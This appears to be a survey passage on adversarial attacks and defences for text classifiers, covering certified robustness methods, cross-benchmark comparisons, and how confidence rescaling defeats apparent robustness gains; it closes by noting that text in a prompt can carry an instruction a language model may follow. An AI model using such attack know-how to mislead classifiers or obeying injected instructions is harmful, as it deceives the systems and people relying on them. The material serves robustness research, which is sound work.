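Jiang and colleagues say that rewriting increases resilience to attackers who adapt to the defence. But in their main experiments, the attacks targeted only the classifier, and the text was rewritten afterwards. Rewriting also can't restore a meaning that the attack has removed. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", for example, and even a perfect paraphrase of the result would leave out the complaint.

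## Can robustness to word changes be proved?

A classifier can withstand every attack in a test and still fail on changes that the attacks never tried. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured this gap for a character-level network they had trained to resist the HotFlip attack. The network classified 74.9 percent of film-review sentences correctly when HotFlip could make up to three typos. A typo could only replace a letter with a neighbouring one on an American keyboard, so no sentence had more than 1,436,026 possible versions. The researchers tried them all, and the network classified every version correctly for only 25.8 percent of the sentences. One change that HotFlip had missed turned "seen" into "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times".

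Certified robustness rests on a proof instead of a search. If A(x) is the perturbation set of a text x, and y is the correct label, the proof must show that

f(x') = y for every x' in A(x).

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which such a proof succeeds. The true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy can be too low because a proof method may fail on a text that no permitted change would flip, and accuracy under attack can be too high because the search may miss a change that works.

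Testing a classifier on every altered version of a text is rarely possible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), an attacker could replace any word in an IMDB review with a similar one, which gave the median review 10^31 possible versions. Robust encodings reduce the number of cases to check by mapping most versions to a few sequences of codes. Classifiers without such encodings need a calculation that covers all the versions at once.

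### Bounding the score with intervals

Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest values that each number in a network can take. In the earlier toy model, "good" is at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.7, −0.3) and "decent" at (0.8, 0.4). Whichever of these words the attacker uses, the first number lies between 0.7 and 1.0 and the second between −0.3 and 0.4.

Suppose a simple classifier gives a word with the numbers a and b the score 1.5a + 0.5b + 0.3. It adds up the scores and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. The lowest possible score for this word is 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the highest is 1.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.0. The word therefore contributes a score in the interval [1.2, 2.0]. If the review's other two words contribute [−0.1, 0.1] and [−0.8, −0.3], the total is at least

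1.2 − 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.3.

No combination of the listed synonyms can make the total negative, even if the attacker changes all three words. In a network with several layers, the program calculates each layer's intervals from those of the layer before. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

The intervals are usually wider than necessary. The upper limit of 2.0 comes from the point (1.0, 0.4), which matches no word, and the highest-scoring word, "good", scores 1.9. Later layers widen the intervals further, because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose two units always produce the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. If every layer doubled the excess width, it would be 4,096 times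 as large after 12 layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with depth and give no usable result for BERT.

Even in shallow networks, the proof rarely succeeds without special training. Jia and colleagues therefore minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss L and an upper bound U on the loss over the whole perturbation set:

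(1 − κ) · L + κ · U

They begin with very narrow intervals and widen them during training. A trainable layer also moves the embeddings so that each word and its synonyms fit into a small box. Without boxes drawn after that layer, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2 percent on their development reviews. These are their results for a convolutional network on IMDB, in percent, with up to eight replacements per word:

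| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random synonym swaps | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The worst-case accuracy of the last network must be between 74.2 and 75.0 percent. For the network trained on random swaps, it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 35.2 percent. An LSTM trained with interval bounds reached only 63.0 percent certified accuracy, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its long chain of calculations.

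The main drawback was that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89 to 81 percent. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Proofs for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues adapted the method to a limited number of changes. They compute the first layer's output for every version of a sentence with a single change, then scale up the differences to allow for two or three. A box around the whole sentence would include versions with every letter changed, which would make the bounds useless. In their exhaustive test with three typos, a network trained on these bounds correctly classified every version of 73.1 percent of the sentences, compared with 25.8 percent for the network trained against HotFlip. The bound-trained network's accuracy on unaltered sentences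 was lower, at 74.2 percent compared with 79.0.

The gain for synonyms was small, from 74.6 to 76.5 percent, probably because there were far fewer combinations for HotFlip to miss. The researchers say a proof requires two passes through the network. But the first layer must also process every version of the text with one change, and some AG News items have 722 of them.

### Voting over masked copies

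Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it can be used on networks of any depth. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a text, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK, which makes the copies by masking most of the words.

Suppose a text has 20 words and each copy shows four of them, chosen at random. If an attacker changes one word, that word is visible in 20 percent of the copies. The other 80 percent are identical to copies of the original text, so the classifier gives them the same labels. At worst, the correct class loses 20 percentage points of the vote. If it had more than 70 percent, it still has more than half.

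For a text of h words with k visible and d changed, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If p is the correct class's share of the vote, the label is safe when p − Δ > 0.5. With 20 words and four visible, this gives:

| Words changed | Copies that show a change | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
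| 1 | 20.0% | over 70.0% |
| 2 | 36.8% | over 86.8% |
| 3 | 50.9% | impossible |

Masking more words reduces the share of copies that show a change, but it leaves the classifier with fewer words to read. The attacker's replacement words can be anything, including misspellings, so the defender doesn't need to guess a synonym list.

The program normally has to estimate p from a sample. If 72 of 100 copies get the correct label, the true share could easily be below 70 percent. RanMASK therefore uses a lower confidence limit. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is about 64 percent for 72 out of 100. For 3,600 out of 5,000 it is about 71 percent, which is enough to certify one changed word. Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 for the proof. An unlucky sample can still put the limit too high, with a probability of up to 5 percent, so the guarantee is statistical,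 unlike one from interval bounds.

### A shortcut in RanMASK's bound

The simple bound assumes that, before the attack, the classifier correctly labelled every copy that shows a changed word. Some of those labels may already have been wrong, so Zeng and colleagues replace the condition with p − βΔ > 0.5, where β is the share of correct labels among copies of the original text that show at least one word the attacker will change.

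This condition is valid if β is known, but β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues picked positions at random, found that β was close to p when many words changed, and used p instead of β. Attackers prefer important words, for which β can be much higher.

Suppose "love" is the only positive word in a 20-word review. The classifier gives a positive label to every copy that shows "love", which is 20 percent of the copies, and to 56 percent of the rest. Then p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.648. With β set to p, the calculation gives 0.648 − 0.648 × 0.2 = 0.518, and the program certifies the review against one changed word. But if an attacker replaces "love" with a word that turns those 20 percent of copies negative, the positive share falls to 0.448 and the label flips. The true value of β is 1, and with that value the review correctly fails the condition.

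RanMASK's published results rely on this approximation, so they are not strict proofs. Zeng and colleagues report that, with 90 percent of the words masked, more than half of AG News items keep the correct label under any change to five words. Clean accuracy was 91.1 percent. For a 40-word item with four words visible, certifying the label against five changes would require 92.7 percent of the vote under the simple bound, but 87.3 percent under the approximate one. *MaskPure* (2024) uses the same approximation in its certificates.

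On SST-2, masking 70 percent of the words gave a median certified robustness of two word changes, with a clean accuracy of 83.3 percent. Masking 30 percent gave a higher accuracy, 92.4 percent, but a median of only one word. At 90 percent, training failed and accuracy dropped to 49.6 percent. The sentiment of a short sentence may depend on a single word, which heavy masking usually hides.

### Voting over synonyms

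*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had earlier used voting to defend against synonym swaps. It makes many copies of the text, replacing each word at random with one from a list of up to 100 related words, and chooses the classifier's most common label across the copies. If the attacker changes "good" to "fine", the replacements come from the list for "fine" instead, so the proof depends on how much the two lists overlap.

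Suppose an attacker can change two words, and the replacement lists share at least 95 percent of their entries for one word and 90 percent for the other. Then at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of the possible copies stay the same, so no class's share of the vote can change by more than 14.5 points. The correct class could lose 14.5 points and its rival could gain 14.5, so a lead of more than 29 points is safe. A word with fewer than 100 relatives has the same list as its synonyms, so swapping it for one of them doesn't affect the vote.

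With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35 percent on IMDB, even if the attacker could swap every word. It used 5,000 copies per review and a 1 percent error level. With a convolutional network, its certified accuracy was 81.16 percent, slightly above the 79.74 percent that Ye and colleagues measured for Jia and colleagues' interval method. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, SAFER reached 24.92 percent and the interval method 14.00 percent.

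Longer lists overlap more but preserve less of the meaning. With 20 words per list, the convolutional network's clean accuracy was 88.47 percent and its certified accuracy was 65.58 percent. With 1,000 words, clean accuracy fell to 67.54 percent and certified accuracy to 65.13 percent, so nearly every correct answer came with a proof.

Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which includes SAFER in its comparisons, reports 76.45 percent on IMDB for its own method, 7.2 percent ahead of the next best. That puts the next best at about 69 percent, well below the figure in the SAFER paper. A different synonym table or base model could explain the gap.

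### Adding and deleting words

RanMASK and SAFER certificates do not hold if an attacker adds even one word, because both methods compare only texts of equal length. *Text-CRS* (2023) extended smoothing to other operations, including insertion and deletion. But Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) write in *CERT-ED* that it covers only one type of operation at a time. They calculate that if an attacker can mix insertions, deletions and substitutions freely, Text-CRS cannot guarantee robustness to even one edit in any text longer than two words.

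CERT-ED deletes random words from each copy instead of masking them. If the attacker adds "truly" to a review and the program deletes it again, the copy is identical to one made from the original. With masking, an extra blank would remain. For a deletion rate q, and vote shares p_1 for the winning class and p_2 for the runner-up, the number of word edits covered is

r = ⌊log(1 − (p_1 − p_2) / 2) / log q⌋

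where the brackets mean rounding down. With q = 0.9 and a vote of 95 to 5 percent, r is 5. Even a unanimous vote gives only 6, however long the text is, because seven edits all disappear from fewer than half the copies. Huang, Marchant and colleagues report the following results with RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
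| AG News topics | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin emails | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN unreliable news | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews unreliable news | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

The median of six for spam is the highest possible with a 90 percent deletion rate. Each text required 1,000 copies to predict the label and 4,000 to compute the certificate, at 95 percent confidence. The process was still about three times faster than RanMASK, probably because the copies are shorter. In the same tests, RanMASK's median on AG News was two words, not five. A different masking rate or a stricter bound could explain part of the gap.

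Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid sampling altogether. Their method, LipsLev, limits how far one character edit can move the scores. If an edit can change the gap between the correct class and another by at most G, and the gap is g, the label is safe for

r = ⌊g / G⌋

edits, taking the smallest result over the other classes. With a gap of 2.4 and G = 1, two edits are safe. G is a Lipschitz constant, which normally describes functions of numbers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that Levenshtein distance makes the idea usable for text, because it is a proper measure of distance between two strings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate a constant for each layer and multiply them together. Dividing each layer's output by its constant during training keeps the product at 1 or below.

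On AG News, LipsLev certified 38.80 percent of items against one edit and 13.93 percent against two, with a clean accuracy of 74.80 percent. An exhaustive test showed that 62.07 percent of items were safe against one edit, so LipsLev failed to certify over a third of the safe items. But a LipsLev proof took about 0.01 seconds, while trying every edit took 29 seconds. Interval bounds took 32 seconds and certified only 29.10 percent, so they are pointless for a single edit, where the exhaustive test was faster and exact.

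Sentiment was much harder. The best certified accuracy on SST-2 was 18.69 percent for one edit and 1.83 percent for two. Keeping G low also limited clean accuracy on SST-2 to between 63 and 67 percent. The same kind of network scored 86 to 89 percent without the limit, and giving every sentence the same label would score 55.7 percent.

All these networks had a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and that their tokenizers add another difficulty by grouping characters into tokens before the network processes them.

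### Certificates for large language models

Voting also works with a model that is available only through an online service. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GPT-3.5, by then an old model. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The program then makes 1,000 versions by replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources, and clusters the versions by their sentence embeddings. It keeps the largest cluster, on the assumption that odd replacements fall outside it, and counts the labels the model gives to the versions in that cluster.

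CluCERT's guarantees covered an average of 1.58 word changes on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. RanMASK's covered 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened inputs. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in masked words.

The proof has several gaps. It covers changes to the shortened input, but an attacker edits the full text and may affect which words remain after shortening. It also assumes that the original and altered texts produce the same version whenever the program replaces all the words in which they differ. This may not hold, because the program replaces each word with a synonym, and the attacker's word may have different synonyms from the original. Wang, Jin and colleagues also use an approximation like RanMASK's, replacing an unknown factor with the vote share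 and assuming independence. The reported numbers are therefore better read as estimates of stability than as guarantees.

Other work certifies robustness on different tasks or against different attacks. *RobustMask* (2025) uses masked copies to protect systems that rank search results. *CR-UTP* (2024) addresses universal perturbations, which are strings of tokens that mislead a model whatever the rest of the input is. If a single visible token from the string can mislead the model, the defence must mask each token in more than half the copies, which makes the input much harder to classify.

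### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only its stated perturbation set. SAFER's 87.35 percent applies only to replacements from its own synonym table, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker writes "terrib1e" or picks a synonym that the table lacks. RanMASK and CERT-ED allow any word but only a few changes. CERT-ED's median guarantee on IMDB covers two edits, while TextFooler changed about 13 words per review when it attacked BERT. Jia and Liang added an eleven-word sentence about Jeff Dean to a paragraph, and eleven insertions are more than any of CERT-ED's medians.

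Covering more changes is not always an improvement. Suppose CERT-ED certifies "The film is not good" as negative for any one edit. Then it must also wrongly label "The film is good" negative. A guarantee that the label won't change is useful only where the correct label doesn't change either. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas detecting fake news usually depends on features spread across the text. A certificate for six arbitrary edits therefore makes more sense for a long news article than for a short review.

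Synonym lists reduce this problem but don't remove it. Jia and colleagues considered grouping each word with its similar words, the words similar to those, and so on, then treating each group as a single word. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in the same group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

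## How do text defences compare under the same tests?

Most robustness figures come from the designers of the defence, who also chose the attack, the synonym lists and the number of texts. Dong, Ji and colleagues reported that BERT trained with ASCC kept 70.2 percent accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack. When Li, Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler against ASCC on the same dataset in 2021, accuracy fell to 19.4 percent. Their benchmark tested many defences against the same attacks. Wang and Lin (2025) built a broader one in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, and the two benchmarks' results conflict on whether training on shifted embeddings is worthwhile.

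### Ten earlier defences under common limits

Li, Xu and colleagues compared ten existing defences and their own FreeLB++, all applied to BERT. Every attack had to obey four limits:

- The altered text needed a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- The attacker could consider at most 50 replacements per word.
- The attacker could change at most 30 percent of the words in an AG News item, or 10 percent in an IMDB review.
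- The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words.

These limits allow 13 changed words and 2,200 queries for a news item of average length (44 words), and 20 changed words and 10,400 queries for an average review (208 words). Li, Xu and colleagues left out the genetic attack because it was very slow and did poorly within the query limit.

Three of the ten defences are new here. MixADA adds blends of training examples to the data, TA-VAT adjusts its embedding shifts token by token, and InfoBERT limits how much information the network keeps about its input. The table gives accuracy in percent:

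| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
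| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ was clearly the best defence against TextFooler, and it raised accuracy on unaltered text. But against BERT-Attack on AG News, six of the ten older defences did better. On IMDB, it beat SAFER by only 1.4 points against BERT-Attack. Each figure for accuracy under attack comes from 1,000 texts and has a margin of error of about three points, so the lead over SAFER could be chance.

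The comparison also favours FreeLB++ because Li, Xu and colleagues ran the older methods with the settings from the original papers, which in FreeLB's case were chosen to improve accuracy on ordinary text. When they also removed PGD's limit on the size of the shift, its accuracy on AG News reached 45.2 percent under TextFooler and 45.3 percent under BERT-Attack. Much of the gap between PGD and FreeLB++ therefore comes from how far each was allowed to search.

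Data augmentation, which requires knowing the attack in advance, did well on AG News but barely helped against BERT-Attack on IMDB.

### Known synonyms and hidden scores

DNE, ASCC and SAFER all need a synonym list. In the main comparison, the attackers took their synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, and the defenders took theirs from GloVe, another set of embeddings. Li, Xu and colleagues then repeated the AG News test with the defenders using the attackers' list. In a separate experiment, they changed how SAFER and RanMASK combine their predictions for the many altered copies of a text. The main comparison averages the class scores over the copies, whereas voting counts only the label that each copy receives. These are the accuracies under TextFooler, in percent:

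| Defence | Main comparison | With the attackers' synonym list | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 78.6 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | – |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | – |
| RanMASK, 5 percent masked | 21.5 | – | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90 percent masked | 37.9 | – | 47.9 |

The defences gained 11 to 16 points from knowing the attacker's list, so experiments that use the same list for attack and defence overstate how well these methods would do against a real attacker.

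Voting appears to help far more, but Li, Xu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a weakness of the attack. TextFooler relies on changes in the classifier's confidence. Suppose a word swap lowers the average confidence over 100 copies from 93 to 88 percent. The attacker keeps the swap and builds on it. If the classifier reports votes instead, all 100 copies may choose the correct label both before and after the swap, so the attacker sees no change and abandons a swap that was helping.

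The two versions of RanMASK support this explanation. Masking 5 percent of a 44-word item hides about two words, so the copies are nearly identical and almost always get the same label. With averaged scores, this version was hardly better than undefended BERT, at 21.5 percent compared with 19.1. Switching to voting added 47 points. When RanMASK masked 90 percent of the words, the copies differed more, the vote shares gave the attacker more information, and voting added only 10 points.

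Hiding the confidence scores hinders an attacker, but a service can do that without voting by returning only labels. Attacks that use only labels also exist, and this experiment did not include one. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores in research on defences, even though they expect voting to help in practice.

### A broader benchmark with a different winner

Wang and Lin objected that the 2021 benchmark covered only two datasets and only defences from before that year. They used six datasets: film-review sentences from SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, paraphrases from MRPC, entailment questions from SciTail, and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from SIQA and CSQA. They attacked whole test sets, such as all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, instead of samples.

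Wang and Lin considered only defences that need no synonym list and work with any network architecture, which ruled out DNE, ASCC and SAFER. RanMASK and FreeLB++ are missing too, so the benchmark does not test the 2021 winner. The seven existing methods tested were PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT, Flooding-X, two kinds of label smoothing, and the high-temperature training proposed by Raina and colleagues, which Wang and Lin call TTSO. They also tested their own variant, TTSO++.

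The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in percent. The last column shows how long it took to train RoBERTa on SST-2, compared with ordinary training.

| Defence | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | MRPC | SciTail | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59 | 3.94 | 2.32 | 44.45 | 1 |
| PGD | 8.73 | 12.85 | 9.86 | 50.19 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 6.66 | 11.48 | 47.04 | 2.6 |
| TA-VAT | 10.71 | 8.26 | 8.70 | 52.21 | 4.2 |
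| Flooding-X | 11.64 | 5.44 | 7.48 | 49.62 | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 12.25 | 13.60 | 6.32 | 48.02 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54 | 11.07 | 5.97 | 50.80 | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 41.63 | 35.27 | 41.62 | 52.02 | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 43.27 | 38.09 | 42.49 | 54.47 | 1.1 |

On unaltered SST-2 sentences, BERT scored 91.54 percent without a defence and 91.76 percent with TTSO++. PGD training took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training on SST-2, 10.2 times on MRPC and 4.1 times on SIQA. By these figures, the kind of defence that needs the least computation is also the strongest by a wide margin. PuRe, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues introduced later in 2025, scored 30.37 percent on SST-2 under the same attack.

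TTSO++ has a much smaller advantage on tasks where the attack does less damage. On SciTail it gained 10 points. With RoBERTa, it raised accuracy under attack from 57.98 to 63.01 percent on SIQA and from 48.24 to 50.89 percent on CSQA.

Flooding-X fell well short of the 100 to 400 percent gains its designers had reported. In these tests, it raised BERT's accuracy under attack by 77 percent on SST-2 and 38 percent on Rotten Tomatoes, but RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 fell from 7.80 to 5.44 percent. Wang and Lin write that the method consistently underperforms the others, although with BERT on SST-2 it beat all three methods that shift embeddings.

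TTSO uses a temperature of 10 throughout training. TTSO++ adjusts the temperature for each text:

T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure. Wang and Lin credit this adjustment for the improvement over TTSO, but with two classes it hardly changes the temperature. The entropy is then at most about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so the temperature always lies between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ beat TTSO by 0.9 to 2.8 points in the table, and Wang and Lin do not report how much their results vary between training runs. They also describe the adjustment inconsistently, writing in one place that uncertainty lowers the temperature and in another that it raises it, as in the formula.

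### Why do the benchmarks disagree about shifted embeddings?

FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 12.5 points on AG News in the first benchmark, but by only 2 points on SST-2 in the second. FreeLB++ raised it by 32 points on AG News.

One difference is the cap on how many words an attack may change. Wang and Lin used the attack's default settings, and Li, Xu and colleagues say that most attacks set no such cap by default. Suppose a defence raises the number of changes needed to fool the classifier from 10 to 16 in a 44-word news item. A cap of 13 changes would make the defence look effective, but without a cap the attacker could make three more changes and the defence would seem to have achieved nothing. Li, Xu and colleagues imposed a cap partly because they considered unlimited attacks too difficult to resist.

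The methods also differ in how far they search. Wang and Lin's version of FreeLB takes five steps of length 0.03 from a starting shift of about 0.05, so it can move an embedding by at most about 0.2. This is well below their nominal limit of 1, so they in effect tested FreeLB++ with a much shorter search. FreeLB++ itself takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The shorter search can't be the whole explanation, however, because ordinary FreeLB also did much better in the first benchmark than in the second.

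Experiments by Raina and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset matters at least as much. They trained DeBERTa with the same short searches and attacked it with TextFooler's default settings on three datasets. These are the accuracies under attack, in percent:

| Training | AG News | Rotten Tomatoes | Twitter emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.63 | 17.82 | 5.77 |
| PGD | 45.86 | 19.92 | 4.88 |
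| FreeLB | 44.13 | 19.51 | 4.93 |

The same methods gained more than 12 points on news topics, about 2 on short reviews, and nothing on tweets. News items may benefit more because they usually contain several words that point to the topic, while the sentiment of a short review can depend on a single word. Li, Xu and colleagues used no short texts of this kind, and Wang and Lin used no news topics or long reviews, so each benchmark's results may be correct for its own datasets.

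### How much of a gain is real?

Raina and colleagues also showed that a classifier can appear more robust without resisting any more altered texts, an effect they call an illusion of robustness. They took a DeBERTa classifier of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and multiplied its class scores by a large number. This raised its average confidence from 97.08 to 99.98 percent but left every label unchanged. Yet its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82 to 54.35 percent.

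The attack failed because it could no longer detect which changes helped. Suppose the correct class scores 40 points more than the other, and swapping a word cuts the gap to 30. In exact arithmetic, confidence in the correct class starts just below 100 percent and falls very slightly. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both values to exactly 100 percent, so the attacker can't tell that the swap removed a quarter of the gap.

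TextFooler also uses these confidence changes to rank the words. Raina and colleagues compared its rankings for the original and the overconfident classifier and found an average rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. Against the overconfident classifier, TextFooler therefore starts by trying to replace the wrong words.

An attacker who can read the class scores can undo the effect with one extra number, a temperature T_a. The attacker collects some unaltered texts with known labels and chooses the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable:

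T_a = argmin_T Σ_i −log p(y_i | x_i; T)

The attacker then divides all the scores by T_a and runs the usual attack on the rescaled outputs. In the example, dividing by 10 turns the gaps of 40 and 30 into 4 and 3, and the confidence visibly falls from 98 to 95 percent. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest, so a text that fools the rescaled classifier also fools the original. This is a simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The table shows its effect on the accuracy of DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler, in percent:

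| Classifier | Usual attack | Attack on rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82 | 17.80 |
| Ordinary training, scores multiplied afterwards | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 19.92 | 19.90 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| FreeLB | 19.51 | 19.50 |
| High temperature with gradient normalisation | 56.62 | 26.83 |

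Gradient normalisation, an easily overlooked detail of some training methods, gives every training update the same overall size. It made the classifiers extremely confident. A researcher could add it to PGD, measure 58 percent accuracy under attack, and sincerely report a large improvement. By contrast, the small gains from ordinary PGD and FreeLB survived the rescaling.

Extremely low confidence can also disrupt an attack, though less strongly. When Raina and colleagues shrank the scores until the average confidence was barely above 50 percent, accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 20.11 to 32.18 percent. Choosing T_a from unaltered texts did not reverse this gain, so they had to search for the T_a that made the attack most effective. That brought accuracy down to 21.98 percent, but the search takes many more queries and is easier for a service to notice.

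Testing a classifier on texts altered to fool a different one exposes fewer errors than rescaling its scores and attacking it directly. Raina and colleagues compared the two methods on a classifier trained with DDi-AT, a variant of PGD that uses gradient normalisation. It classified 52.47 percent of the texts correctly when TextFooler had altered them to fool an ordinary classifier. Attacking its rescaled scores directly reduced this to 18.36 percent.

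High-temperature training is the only method in the table that keeps a substantial gain after rescaling. Its accuracy was 8 points above that of ordinary training with the same gradient normalisation. Under the usual attack, it had appeared almost 38 points better than that rescaled baseline, so about a fifth of the apparent gain was real. The experiment used a temperature of 200, and results varied considerably between training runs (standard deviation 4.57 points).

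This casts doubt on the winner of Wang and Lin's benchmark. Wang and Lin attribute the success of TTSO and TTSO++ to correcting the miscalibration behind the illusion of robustness. But training at a temperature of 10 pushes the scores apart, so the classifier can become extremely confident when used at the normal temperature of 1. Wang and Lin attacked their classifiers with the default settings and do not report a test with rescaled scores.

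Raina and colleagues ran such a test with BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, also with a training temperature of 10. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.01 to 25.88 percent, a gain of about 5 points. Wang and Lin reported a gain of 31 points for TTSO on the same dataset, so most of that gain may not be real. Checking this would require attacking Wang and Lin's own classifiers with rescaled scores.

Wang and Lin measured 3.94 percent accuracy for undefended BERT on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler, while Raina and colleagues measured 21.01 percent, although both say they used the TextAttack library's default settings. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was almost the same, at 85.55 and 85.08 percent. The 17-point difference under attack is larger than the gain from most of the defences in either paper, so figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the model, dataset and attack have the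 same names.

The real benefit of a high temperature also depends on the data. On AG News, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46 to 23.50 percent. When Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 of the training texts, a temperature of 10 raised that accuracy from 32.33 to 38.33 percent. They leave explaining the difference to future work.

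### Attacks from before 2021

Wang and Lin say they chose TextFooler and TextBugger partly because the standard software includes them. TextAttack contains only attacks developed before 2021, and OpenAttack, another widely used library, has none from after 2020. Researchers can run these attacks easily, but they may have to adapt someone else's code to run a newer one.

Recent papers on defences still rely on the same attacks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its method with eleven others on BERT, with TextFooler as the only attack. Its tests on smaller networks add attacks from 2018 to 2020 and use 1,000 sampled texts per dataset. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which introduces a detector of altered texts, uses four attacks that it calls state of the art: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues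 proposed in 2020.

*RTD-Guard* excludes character-level attacks on the grounds that spelling checkers often filter them easily, but many got past the spelling checker After the Deadline in tests by Pruthi and colleagues.

Old attacks can show that an undefended classifier is vulnerable, since TextFooler alone brings BERT's accuracy close to zero on short reviews. Surviving them is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because their designers could not have anticipated the defence. Newer attacks would help, but the age of the attack isn't the main problem. TextFooler was already several years old when Raina and colleagues used it to cut DDi-AT's accuracy from 56.54 to 18.36 percent by changing only the temperature.

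## How well do large language models withstand altered text?

Most of the classifiers in these tests are BERT and its relatives, which usually have a few hundred million parameters and learn one task from labelled texts. A large language model can have many billions of parameters, and it can sort reviews when asked, without special training. In the most careful recent benchmark, synonym swaps flipped fewer than one in ten of such a model's correct answers, while adding a misleading argument flipped more than three quarters.

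### Classifying with a prompt

A classification prompt can contain an instruction, a few solved examples and the text to classify. All three reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so an attacker might alter any of them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, therefore count the quality of the task description and the examples as part of the robustness problem. The operator of a service normally writes the instruction and lets outsiders supply only the text. But the text can contain a sentence that reads like an instruction, and the model may follow it.

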